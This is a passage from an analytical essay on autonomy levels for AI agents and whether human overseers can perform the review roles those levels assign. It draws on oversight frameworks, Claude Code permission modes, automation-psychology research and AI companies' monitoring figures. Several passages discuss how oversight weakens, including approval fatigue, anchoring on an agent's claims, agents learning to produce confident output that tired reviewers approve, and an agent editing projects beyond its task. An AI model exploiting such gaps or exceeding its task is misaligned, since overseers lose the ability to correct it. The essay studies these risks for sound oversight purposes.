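| Feng and colleagues | The user, who may be an AI | "Consequential" ones at L4 | Shared progress at L2, logs at L5 | Stated at every level | The agent waits for approvals | Nothing |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | The "principal" | "Critical" decisions at A.3 | Nothing | Taking control at A.2 | Ready at any time at A.2 | Nothing |
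| Morris and colleagues | Nothing beyond "a human" | Nothing | Nothing | Full control of a tool | Nothing | Nothing |
| Zheng and colleagues | A supervisor at A3 | At A3, any that nobody can reverse or contain | Nothing | Interrupting and reversing at A3 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Safin and Balta | A human, not further specified | Sorted by how hard they are to undo | Nothing | Approving at L4, intervening at L5 | The agent waits for approvals at L4 | Nothing |
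| Porter and colleagues | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | When people look, but not how fast they must act | Nothing |

Feng and colleagues' levels are the best on power, as expected of levels based on what the user can do. Safin and Balta's are the best on actions, because a company could check each of its agent's tools and require approval for everything at L5 agency. This would supply most of the list missing from the coding agent's policy.

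Adding another axis of this kind wouldn't fill the empty reliability column. All these scales describe an agent or an arrangement between an agent and people, but the share of faults that reviewers catch depends on how well the people perform. Two companies with identical scores on every axis could therefore have very different catch rates.

### Setting controls by level

These papers make a modest case for levels, and much of it is persuasive. None proposes a level as a complete oversight rule, so the gaps are mainly an objection to using levels that way.

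One argument for levels is that they give people a shared vocabulary. When Porter and colleagues asked 16 researchers and practitioners to try the INSYTE framework, 15 could see a use for it in their work, and they valued it most for communication between groups such as engineers and non-technical staff. The trial was small and tested whether people liked the framework, not whether two people would score the same system alike. The benefit is still plausible, because a team that has to fill in the oversight axis will at least discuss who reads the logs.

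*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls for a single autonomy framework to replace several overlapping ones, and adopts six levels of human intervention in research. At its Level 3, a system chooses and runs experiments to answer a question that people have set. This definition doesn't match L3, A.3 or A3 in the other frameworks, which makes the levels less useful as a shared vocabulary.

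Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also want rules to be proportionate to each agent. They warn that without gradations, regulators may apply identical standards to very different agents, which would burden some needlessly and leave dangerous gaps in the regulation of others.

In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) propose a procedure for classifying an agent's risk based partly on its autonomy level. A company picks one of Feng and colleagues' five levels for its agent, then scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as the sensitivity of its data and the reversibility of its actions. An agent is high-risk if it is at L5 or scores 3 on any dimension. It is low-risk only if every score is 1, and most others are medium-risk.

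Each risk tier has its own controls. Low-risk agents need documentation, audit logs and basic human oversight. Medium-risk agents also need controls such as a kill switch and enhanced monitoring. High-risk agents need continuous monitoring, third-party validation and perhaps board approval. These controls give overseers some of the power and information that an autonomy level alone does not specify, but they don't set a response time or catch rate.

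The autonomy level has little effect on an agent's risk rating in ARC. Autonomy is also one of the twelve dimensions, and an agent that runs with no real-time oversight scores 3 on it, which makes the agent high-risk whatever its level. The other dimensions explain more of the differences between the examples. Liu and colleagues rate a typical decision-support system high-risk because it may handle regulated data, even though it is only at L1 or L2.

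Liu and colleagues' scoring can also go wrong. They rate a typical payments agent as medium-risk and give it 1 for action authority, a score their rubric reserves for agents that only read or advise. Under the rubric, agents with full authority to execute transactions get a 3, which would have made this agent high-risk. Liu and colleagues call the examples illustrative and acknowledge that different users may reach different scores.

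The reason given for ARC's strict rule on high scores is that no number of safe properties should offset a single dangerous one. This principle suits payments and medical records, but it works less well for autonomy, which is dangerous mainly in combination with other properties. At L5, the nightly agent would be high-risk and could need third-party validation before posting a summary of error reports. The rule would be more sensible if running unsupervised counted as high-risk only for agents that can also change something important or reach sensitive data.

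## Assigning a level to an agent in use

A rule that attaches duties to a level can be applied only after somebody decides which level an agent has. People who propose a scale can pick examples that fit it, but a company has to classify the agent it already uses, which may be a coding agent that has been running for six months with settings that several employees have changed. Researchers have proposed only a few ways to do this.

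### Certificates and assisted evaluations

Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, issue "autonomy certificates" to developers. A certificate would set the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and operating environment. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The outside body would run private tests, then either issue the certificate or ask for a better agent or a better case. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before working with the agent.

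A new tool or environment would invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to apply again, perhaps with a quicker review for minor changes. This is right in principle, because a coding agent that gains access to the customer database should be reviewed again, but it would be a lot of work. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents and found that 20 support the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting new tools. A customer could connect a new tool to such an agent in an afternoon and invalidate its certificate without telling the developer.

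Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent attempts benchmark tasks with a user, either a person or another AI, available to help. In the first round the user does nothing. If the agent reaches a chosen pass rate, it is at L5. If it falls short, the user gives approvals in the next round, as at L4, then feedback, as at L3, and so on. The agent's level is the one at which it first reaches the pass rate. Reaching L1 takes five rounds, so evaluators can save money by starting from a guess at the agent's level.

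The level depends on the pass rate the evaluators require. Suppose the coding agent completes 85% of its tasks alone and 92% with approvals. It is at L5 if the evaluators require 80%, and at L4 if they require 90%.

The method also measures capability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate from autonomy. It works for a strong agent that always stops for approval, because that agent would stall in the first round and be placed at L4. But if a weak agent never stops for approval, the evaluation would place it below L5 or fail to place it at all, even though such an agent is at L5 by definition.

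As far as the essay shows, nobody has tried either proposal, and Feng and colleagues call the evaluation a sketch. The certificate also requires the harder kind of evidence, because an agent that asked before every release during the tests might later release something without asking.

### Reading the code

*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) scores five attributes of an agent by reading its orchestration code, without running the agent. Orchestration code is the software that passes messages between the language model, its tools and the user. The first two attributes in the table below concern the agent's impact, and the other three concern oversight.

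| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Tools set up for specific actions | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | A container that protects the host machine | Open access to the internet and the host machine |
| Orchestration | Agents interact in a fixed order | Flexible, but with a limit on the number of exchanges | No set end |
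| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Three researchers used this scheme to score ten applications that developers had built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. Their agreement was 0.64 overall, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was highest for orchestration (0.67) and lowest for actions (0.30). The low agreement on actions is a problem for oversight, because an overseer most needs to know what the agent can do. Developers can add their own tools, so the framework's settings don't show all of an agent's possible actions.

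The setting for human input can also be misleading. AutoGen lets a developer choose "always", "terminate" or "never", but an agent set to "always" can continue after a delay if the developer has given it an automatic reply. The person's role is then closer to vetoing actions than approving them.

Applications that contain several agents were also hard to score. Cihon and colleagues describe Dream Team, which develops software, and GraphRAG, which reasons over data, in the same terms. Each has one subagent that needs a human, while the subagents that do the work run without one. Their scoring guide puts mixed cases in the middle, but they scored Dream Team "higher" for human in the loop and GraphRAG "lower". The code may contain a good reason for the difference, but another inspector couldn't get it from the guide.

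The method produces five scores but no overall level, and it was tried on only ten applications of one framework, AutoGen. It also can't show how users and agents interact, as Feng and colleagues point out. The trial did usefully show that one application, Composio, consistently overrode AutoGen's default and ran code outside the protective container. An inspector can establish this with little effort and without running any risky tests.

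### Why one label fits badly

Staufer and colleagues have applied the five user roles to real products, using public documents rather than tests. They found that most agents operate across a range of levels. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, covers four of the five levels, from L1 to L4. ChatGPT Agent runs from L2 to L4. Businesses use HubSpot's Breeze to build agents for their own workflows. It is at L1 to L3 while someone designs an agent, and at L5 once that agent starts automatically when certain data changes.

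One cause is that the tasks are open-ended, with no limit as tight as a car's operating domain. A person can use the same chat window to ask a question or to have an agent act on a website, and may not realise which requests will make the agent act.

Permissions also change from one user and session to the next. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes for Claude Code, from asking before most edits and commands to asking about almost nothing. Users can switch modes during a session and add rules for particular tools. In "auto mode", a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. If that model blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, so the level can change without anyone choosing to change it. Auto mode doesn't fit the five user roles well either, because the reviewing model, rather than the user, approves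 actions, and the user can still step in, which an observer can't.

An agent's level can vary within a single task even if nobody changes the settings. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which coding agents help scientists run computing workflows. At the default level, "approve", agents edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They must ask before submitting any workflow or writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, where a changed file could alter the agents' own permissions. These rules are sensible, but a scientist who knew only the label would probably expect to approve the project edits as well.

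Finally, agents can delegate work to subagents, and even in Claude Code's manual mode, the agent can start one without approval. Under Feng and colleagues' definitions, the coding agent is then the subagent's user, so the developer could be an approver for the first agent while the second has no human user. People find this delegation hard to follow in practice. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and one interviewee said of subagents' activities and instructions that "you can't really perceive that".

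An agent may be assigned the correct level and still lack the controls that define that level. An L5 user is supposed to have an emergency off switch, but Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop Breeze's agents.

### A thousand actions

Suppose the company's coding agent takes 1,000 actions in a day. It takes 940 without asking. Another 50 go ahead after ten minutes unless somebody objects, and the remaining 10, all releases, wait for approval.

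On the short version of the ten-level scale, an action that waits for approval is level 5, and one that goes ahead unless a person vetoes it in time is level 6. The 940 actions need dividing further. Suppose 925 are reads, edits and tests that the agent lists afterwards, which makes them level 7. The other 15 start subagents, and the agent reports these actions only if asked, so they are level 8.

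| Classify the agent by | Deciding actions | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Its most common action | 925 reads, edits and tests | 7 |
| Its least supervised action | 15 subagent starts | 8 |
| Its highest-stakes action | 10 releases | 5 |

Without the 15 subagent starts, the first two rules would both give level 7, and the third would still give level 5. The average level over all 1,000 actions is 6.945, but it means little because the levels are ranks.

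Counting tasks instead of actions changes the result again. If the 1,000 actions made up 40 tasks, the ten releases belonged to at most ten of them, so at least 30 tasks finished without anyone approving anything. A manager who classified the agent by its typical task would conclude that it doesn't wait for approval.

The highest-stakes rule seems the best suited to oversight, but it is easy to apply circularly. The company may consider releases its riskiest actions because they are the ones it requires approval for. If one of the 925 actions the agent took without asking edited the file that controls who can log in, the highest-stakes action of the day may have been at level 7. Someone has to rank the actions by possible harm before checking which ones need approval.

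The frameworks don't agree on a rule for assigning a level, and most don't give one. Sheridan and Verplank didn't need one because their levels applied to a single decision. SAE's driving levels imply that the moments that depend most on a human decide the level, since a robotaxi that ever needs a remote driver is at Level 3. By analogy, the ten releases would decide the coding agent's level.

Feng and colleagues' certificate sets a maximum level, which suggests classifying an agent by its least supervised behaviour. However, their L4 already allows unsupervised work between approvals, so the coding agent stays at L4 whatever it does the other 990 times. This is a strength of defining levels by the user's role, although the 50 actions with a veto window have no obvious place among the five roles. Cihon and colleagues score mixed arrangements as "middle". For platforms on which customers build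 agents, Staufer and colleagues rate the most capable version that a customer could readily configure, whether or not anybody has configured it.

A regulator who wrote "L4" into a rule without choosing among these methods would leave the choice to each company.

### How users change the settings

The best evidence on how people set these levels comes from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published by Anthropic, which sells the agent Claude Code. The paper covers millions of interactions, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

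Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They interrupted about 9% of turns, where a turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops, compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, and it would mean that experienced users move from being in the loop to being on the loop. But the people who reach 750 sessions may differ from those who give up after ten, and they may attempt harder tasks that need more correction. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the shift away from approving each step may only reflect users finding a setting they had wanted from the start.

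For Anthropic's other customers, who build their own agents on its models, the study covered nearly a million individual uses of tools, such as running a command or sending a message. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. That figure is probably too high, because the AI model that classified them sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when there was none. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000 actions, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Classifying agents by their most common action would miss nearly all of these.

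Anthropic concludes that an agent's autonomy in practice depends on the model, the user and the product together, so tests before deployment can't fully characterise it. If so, an autonomy certificate could limit what an agent may do, but it couldn't show how much supervision the agent is currently getting.

Newer figures suggest that users have gone further. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from August, reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that bypasses permission checks. Users approve 97% of the permission prompts they do see, up from 93% in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), published in March. But they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so approving a prompt and approving a plan are quite different activities, even in the same product.

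On 14 August Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Users who had already chosen a default kept it unless they accepted an offer to switch. Anthropic changed the level of automation for everyone else, so anyone who had classified their company's agent in July by its default setting would have had to reclassify it.

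Salerno and colleagues provide evidence from outside Anthropic, though it is self-reported. In their survey, 70% said they watch an agent more closely when the work is important or risky, and 32% said they watch it less once it has proved reliable. About 31% said they are more careful with permissions at work than on personal projects. One interviewee with three hours to deliver something described generating the code, testing it and shipping it without reading it. These accounts suggest that the same person may use the same agent at different levels at different times.

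### A level for each action or task

Defenders of levels have a good reply to these objections, which is to classify each kind of action instead of the whole agent, much as SAE classifies the features of a car. A company could assign level 7 to a coding agent's edits, 6 to its changes to shared code and 5 to its releases. This avoids the thousand-action problem because nobody has to combine the levels. Claude Code's permission rules already work roughly this way, since a user can allow one command, require a prompt for another and block a third in every mode.

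Assigning levels by tool, environment and kind of user adds complexity. A company with 30 tools, three environments and two kinds of user has 30 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations to consider. Most would share a setting, but somebody has to check which ones do.

A single permission can also cover many kinds of action. An agent allowed to run Python programs can do almost anything a program can do. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 43% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written rules about as broad as this, and it now disregards such rules in auto mode. "Run a command" may therefore be assigned level 7 even though the commands an agent runs can include a release.

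One way to shorten the list is to sort actions by consequence. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Salerno et al., 2026) tested this with 113 people without professional software backgrounds. They set one standing rule for each kind of consequence, such as spending, sending or deleting, and then supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Their rules blocked less overreach than either approving each action or having a model review it. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to make decisions during the day, and they explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. The idea may still suit a company whose security staff write the rules, but the study gives no reason to expect ordinary users to write good ones.

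Assigning levels by task is easier to explain. A developer could let the agent fix spelling in the documentation without approval but require approval throughout a database migration. This relies on the agent staying within the task. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. It had permission to edit all of them, so it would not have broken a rule that covered only permissions.

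The blogger Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe, and would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. A company that can do this can remove entries from the list. For example, a coding agent that can't release software doesn't need a level for releases.

For the rest, the company would probably do best to list a few serious actions, each with its own level, and set one default for everything else. PegasusAI Studio's rules come close to this and fit in a paragraph. A regulator could no longer count "L4 agents", but it could ask how many companies let an agent release software without approval, which is closer to what it needs to know.

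## Whether people can perform the role a level assigns

Once the company has decided that its coding agent's releases must wait for approval, it can name a release engineer to approve them. This makes clear whose job it is to catch a faulty release, but it doesn't ensure that the engineer can catch one. Research from other industries suggests that automation can make that job harder.

### The tasks that automation leaves behind

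*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem in process plants and cockpits. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as they can, and leave operators the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate. Operators are then usually left to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

Taking over from an automated system is hard because skills fade without use. An experienced operator can move an industrial plant to a new setting smoothly in a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and sets it swinging around the target. After months of watching a machine do this, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one, and may not know whether a fault or their own clumsy corrections are causing the swings. Operators usually have to take over when something unusual has happened, which takes more skill than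 normal operation.

Operators who monitor an automated plant also lack an up-to-date picture of it. Bainbridge mentions that operators who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to respond quickly to an alarm doesn't have that time.

Experiments on vigilance found that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can replace the person watching, but somebody then has to notice if the alarm stops working. Managers sometimes made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The release engineer can likewise click "approve" without paying attention, so a record of the click is weak evidence of attention.

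Bainbridge argued that people have "an impossible task" when they monitor a computer that makes better decisions than they do. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether they seem acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, the operator has no clear basis for judging.

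Her paper is mostly an argument, supported by a few studies and examples from industry, and not all of it carries over to AI agents. The half-hour limit applies to quiet displays, whereas someone reviewing a coding agent's work usually has too much to look at. The argument about skill carries over better, and it also implies that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice. If the coding agent proposes one dangerous release a year, the release engineer gets only one real chance in that year to practise stopping it.

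### Taking over after a failure

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this question in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (1995). Participants did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that gives advice in a specialised field. The system then failed, and they had to make the decisions themselves. The study also measured situation awareness, or how well people perceive and understand what is going on around them.

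Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much control people had while the system worked was a major factor in how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had shifted from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

The widest test of the idea is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues, which combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system had a higher degree if it did more at the same stage of a task, or if it also took on a later stage, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information. For each experiment, Onnasch and her colleagues ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, then calculated how well the two rankings matched. A score of +1 means the measured result always rose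 with automation, and −1 means it always fell.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The 1995 experiment scored −0.84 both for performance after the breakdown and for situation awareness, and zero for workload.

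On average, more automation helped while it worked and hurt when it failed. Wickens called this the "lumberjack effect", because higher trees fall harder. But results varied a lot between experiments. Only five of the nine experiments on automation failures found that people did worse with more automation, and two of the eleven on situation awareness found that more automation improved it.

Many researchers had hoped to avoid the trade-off by choosing an intermediate degree of automation. According to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, they reasoned that a person who stayed partly in the loop would keep their skills and awareness while still getting most of the benefit. The meta-analysis found no intermediate degree that avoided the trade-off, and each increase in automation seemed to add some risk.

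The step from automation that only gathers or analyses information to automation that also selects an action seemed to matter more than the others. In the six experiments that compared the two, the correlation with routine performance was +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The proposed explanation is that people who have to choose an action themselves keep a better grasp of the situation. For the coding agent, this would be the difference between laying out the test results for the release engineer and recommending a release.

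The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured how well people performed by hand after a breakdown, and members of the same Berlin research group ran both. The idea is plausible and a company would be sensible to act on it, but two experiments are too few to support a rule that treats every system beyond that boundary as dangerous.

### Nuclear control rooms

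Jamieson and Skraaning, who criticised levels as a design tool, also doubted that the meta-analysis applied to skilled work. Only four of its 18 experiments included participants other than students. Only one of those four measured how well people performed manually after the automation failed. It tested air traffic controllers and found no significant effect.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) reports their own experiment. Licensed crews followed realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant's control room, either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. The crews' measured situation awareness rose as the support increased, although it should have fallen according to the lumberjack model. The expected effects on workload and on handling failures didn't appear either.

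Jamieson and Skraaning had already presented this experiment alongside three others in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018). In one, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. The researchers searched the data for moments when operators had lost track of what was happening and found 17 probable cases. After experts reviewed these, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred. In another experiment, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without affecting how people handled failures, although most participants were engineers and worked alone instead of in crews.

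The remaining study, from 1998, is relevant to how levels are assigned. Experts had classified six control-room scenarios as high or low in automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classification by comparing the number of automatic devices, and how long they were active, with the work people did by hand. They got different answers from different formulas and found that "almost any" classification was possible. Unless people can tell which of two scenarios is more automated, they can't use the difference to predict how well operators will perform.

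Supporters of the lumberjack model replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020). Their main objection was that the model concerns what happens when an automated aid stops or gives bad advice, whereas in the test a valve in the plant stuck and the computerised procedures kept working. Better support from a working aid might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve.

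They also objected to how the experiment measured situation awareness. Operators had to say how important various readings were, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Eight crews might have been too few to reveal a difference, and the experiment had no measure of routine performance for comparison. The operators' own ratings of being out of the loop did follow the model's prediction, and Wickens and colleagues thought the paper had dismissed them too easily.

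Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their sceptical conclusion in their reply, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). Whether or not a stuck valve is a fair test of the lumberjack model, the experiment doesn't show that crews can cope when their aid misleads them. This matters for AI agents because an overseer mostly has to catch the agent's own mistakes.

Another weakness of the experiment is that every scenario involved a stuck valve, so only the first is likely to have surprised anyone. Even allowing for these flaws, the experiment doesn't support the lumberjack model, which still has very little evidence from professionals doing their own jobs. Wickens and colleagues accept that whether the model applies to complex work is still an open question.

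### What a level predicts about performance

Even if the lumberjack effect held everywhere, a regulator still couldn't tell from a level how many mistakes an overseer would catch. The meta-analysis recorded which condition did significantly better, but not by how much. Suppose reviewers catch 95% of faults with little automation and 85% with more. If the difference is statistically significant, the experiment scores −1. A drop from 95% to 40% would also score −1, although most companies could accept only the smaller drop.

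The rankings also work only within an experiment, and only when one system is clearly more automated than the other. Onnasch and her colleagues could not rank a system that does a lot of analysis but leaves the choice to a person against one that does little analysis but makes the choice itself. Two competing coding agents could easily differ in this way.

Research on cars has a similar problem. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed. Some studies found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some found that drivers looked away from the road much more often. Level 2 drivers have the same duty to watch the road in every study, so the duty can't explain why they behaved differently.

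The evidence is more useful as a warning to designers. A company that lets its agent do more should expect its reviewers to be less prepared for a failure, and should find out how much less prepared they are in its own workplace.

### Reviewing an agent's work

Someone overseeing an AI agent has to follow its written reasoning, the tools it picks, the instructions it passes to them and any changes to its plan. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents produce this material faster than people can read it. To approve a step properly, a person needs to know the task well, remember what the agent has already done and anticipate side effects.

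Automation bias and anchoring both make this harder. Anchoring makes people more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own view. If the release engineer reads the agent's message "all tests pass, ready to release" before looking at the code, the agent has already influenced the review.

Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that systems meant to support a decision often automate it unintentionally, so the person who is supposed to decide risks becoming a passive supervisor. This could happen to the release engineer, who might stop making the decision even though the agent's level hadn't changed and the release still waited for approval.

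Mitchell and colleagues cite a study by Dhanorkar and others in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. The developers also assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests, which are automatic checks on small pieces of a program. These shortcuts are reasonable when time is short, but the first fails if the agent departs from its plan, and the second fails if the tests don't cover the broken code.

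The shortcuts may help explain why, in Anthropic's figures, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. Someone who has read a plan carefully and trusts the agent to follow it has less reason to study each later prompt. If so, users exercise most of their oversight when they review the plan, and a policy that relies on counts of approved prompts would be using the wrong measure.

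At a large enough scale, people can't look at most of what agents do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of its agents' work each week. Other AI systems filter and summarise these, and people then review about 50, or one in 2,000. The figure covers only reviews for harmful behaviour, so other people may have read the work for other reasons. But the reviewers depend on the filter to choose the right 50, so Bainbridge's question about who notices when the alarm isn't working applies here too.

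### What an approval rate can show

"Approval fatigue" means that people who face repeated permission prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. The idea is plausible, but a 97% approval rate alone doesn't show whether anyone is reviewing carelessly.

Suppose developers see 1,000 prompts and refuse 30. If 30 of the proposed actions were bad, the developers may have caught every one. If 100 were bad, they caught at most 30%. They may also have refused 30 harmless actions and let all the bad ones through. The approval rate is 97% in each case. To tell these cases apart, someone has to know which actions deserved refusal.

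A rise in the rate, like the one Anthropic reported between March and August, is equally hard to interpret. Users may have grown tired or more trusting, but the agent may also have proposed fewer bad actions. The mix of prompts may have changed too, since people who leave permission checks on differ from those who turn them off.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest measures that track reviewers' attention more closely. A company can check whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, whether reviewers spend no longer on complicated actions than on simple ones, and whether they ask for more information when more is at stake. None of these is conclusive, because people get faster as they get better at a job. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may change how they work just to score well. Planting known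 errors avoids some of the ambiguity, because the company then knows which actions the reviewer should have refused.

### Does oversight weaken the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", so a company that relies on human review gradually weakens its reviewers' ability to do it. As agents do more of the work, people practise less, lose the skill and critical judgment needed to assess it, and approve it more readily.

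Developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate AI systems. If tired overseers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, agents may learn to produce more of it, which would make careful review even harder. This could happen without anyone intending it, wherever developers treat approval as a sign that an action was correct.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper and reports no new experiment, so each step of its argument depends on other research. The evidence that people lose skills they stop using is fairly good and goes back to Bainbridge's work on process operators. The evidence on generative AI is newer. Mitchell and colleagues cite work linking extended use to weaker critical thinking, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which they describe as initial evidence. They also cite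 developers who say they find checking agents stultifying.

Applying this to people who oversee agents is an inference. Writing an essay with a chatbot is different from reviewing a release, and a developer who feels bored may still catch the faults. Following the same reviewers for a year and comparing how many faults they caught at the beginning and the end would provide stronger evidence. The training loop is more speculative. Mitchell and colleagues call it a "potential" feedback loop and support it with findings that people prefer and trust models that flatter them, which make the loop plausible but don't show that it has affected any agent.

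The slogan also combines two problems that need different remedies. Reviewing for too long causes fatigue, which a break or a shorter shift can relieve. People also lose skill when they stop doing the underlying work, and an engineer who hasn't written code for two years won't regain it by resting. An engineer who reviews releases in the afternoon but writes code without the agent every morning may keep the skill while doing plenty of oversight. Mitchell and colleagues' practical advice is more precise than the slogan because it includes both enforced breaks and regular work without AI.

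They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, often partway through a long plan. This difference is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but not to rule it out. The nuclear crews had training, colleagues beside them and procedures to follow, and they handled the stuck valves about equally well at every degree of automation. A developer approving prompts alone between meetings has none of that support, though an employer could provide some of it.

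Several of the paper's other proposals would change the release engineer's job without changing the agent's level. The engineer could record a verdict before seeing the agent's recommendation, which should reduce anchoring. The agent could present related changes together instead of interrupting for each one. The company could divide long tasks among several people and make sure that the reviewer gains nothing from a quick release.

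Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people like systems less when those systems discourage them from relying too heavily on AI. If a company lets its developers choose their own review screen, they may therefore choose one that is pleasant to use but leads them to catch fewer faults.

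## Automation levels as a public measure at AI companies

AI companies have started to use automation levels to describe their own research. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models "lead" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The scale behind that figure had appeared in a newsletter three months earlier. By mid-November, a California state agency was recommending that the law require similar reports.

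### Epoch AI's task list

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, proposes listing everything that AI researchers do and tracking how much of it AI has taken over, to show how close AI is to doing AI research by itself. Forecasters usually estimate this by extending trends in things that are easy to measure, such as the computing power that goes into a model or the length of the tasks it can finish.

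O\*NET is a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. Economists use it to study automation, but its entry for computer research scientists is too broad for this purpose. The entry's first task is analysing problems to develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which describes nearly everything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's list has over sixty narrower tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. The "Run" category, for example, covers watching training runs for problems, keeping large computer clusters healthy and keeping the finished model available to users. Epoch AI tried to list two parts of a task separately where AI seemed likely to take them over at very different times.

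Epoch AI then rated how far current AI automates each task. The table paraphrases its rubric.

| Level | What AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | The whole task |
| 1 | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The task, much as before |
| 2 "Assists" | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drives most of it and reviews everything |
| 3 "Collaborates" | Large chunks, under close direction | Makes the decisions and puts the pieces together |
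| 4 "Leads" | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects and approves the output |
| 5 "Autonomous" | The task from end to end | Little or nothing |

Epoch AI calls this method "quite subjective" and hopes somebody will find a better one, such as benchmarks inside the companies. It also warns that the list of tasks reflects how people do research today, so it could miss progress that future AI systems make in ways that don't resemble human research.

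The rubric is the only one of these scales designed to track a whole company's work, but it has a more immediate problem for oversight because each level combines how much the AI does with what the person does. These usually change together, but they don't have to. Only level 2 mentions reviewing everything. At level 4 the person approves the output, but the rubric doesn't specify whether they have to read it first, and neither does level 5 of the ten-level scale.

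### Anthropic's 26%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates its computing power. To measure how much research AI does, Anthropic used Epoch AI's six levels but compiled a much longer list of tasks from its own records.

凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its internal AI R&D. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. It grouped them into 542 nested categories, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude then researched how each kind of task gets done and how much of it AI does, and a separate Claude model assigned each an automation level.

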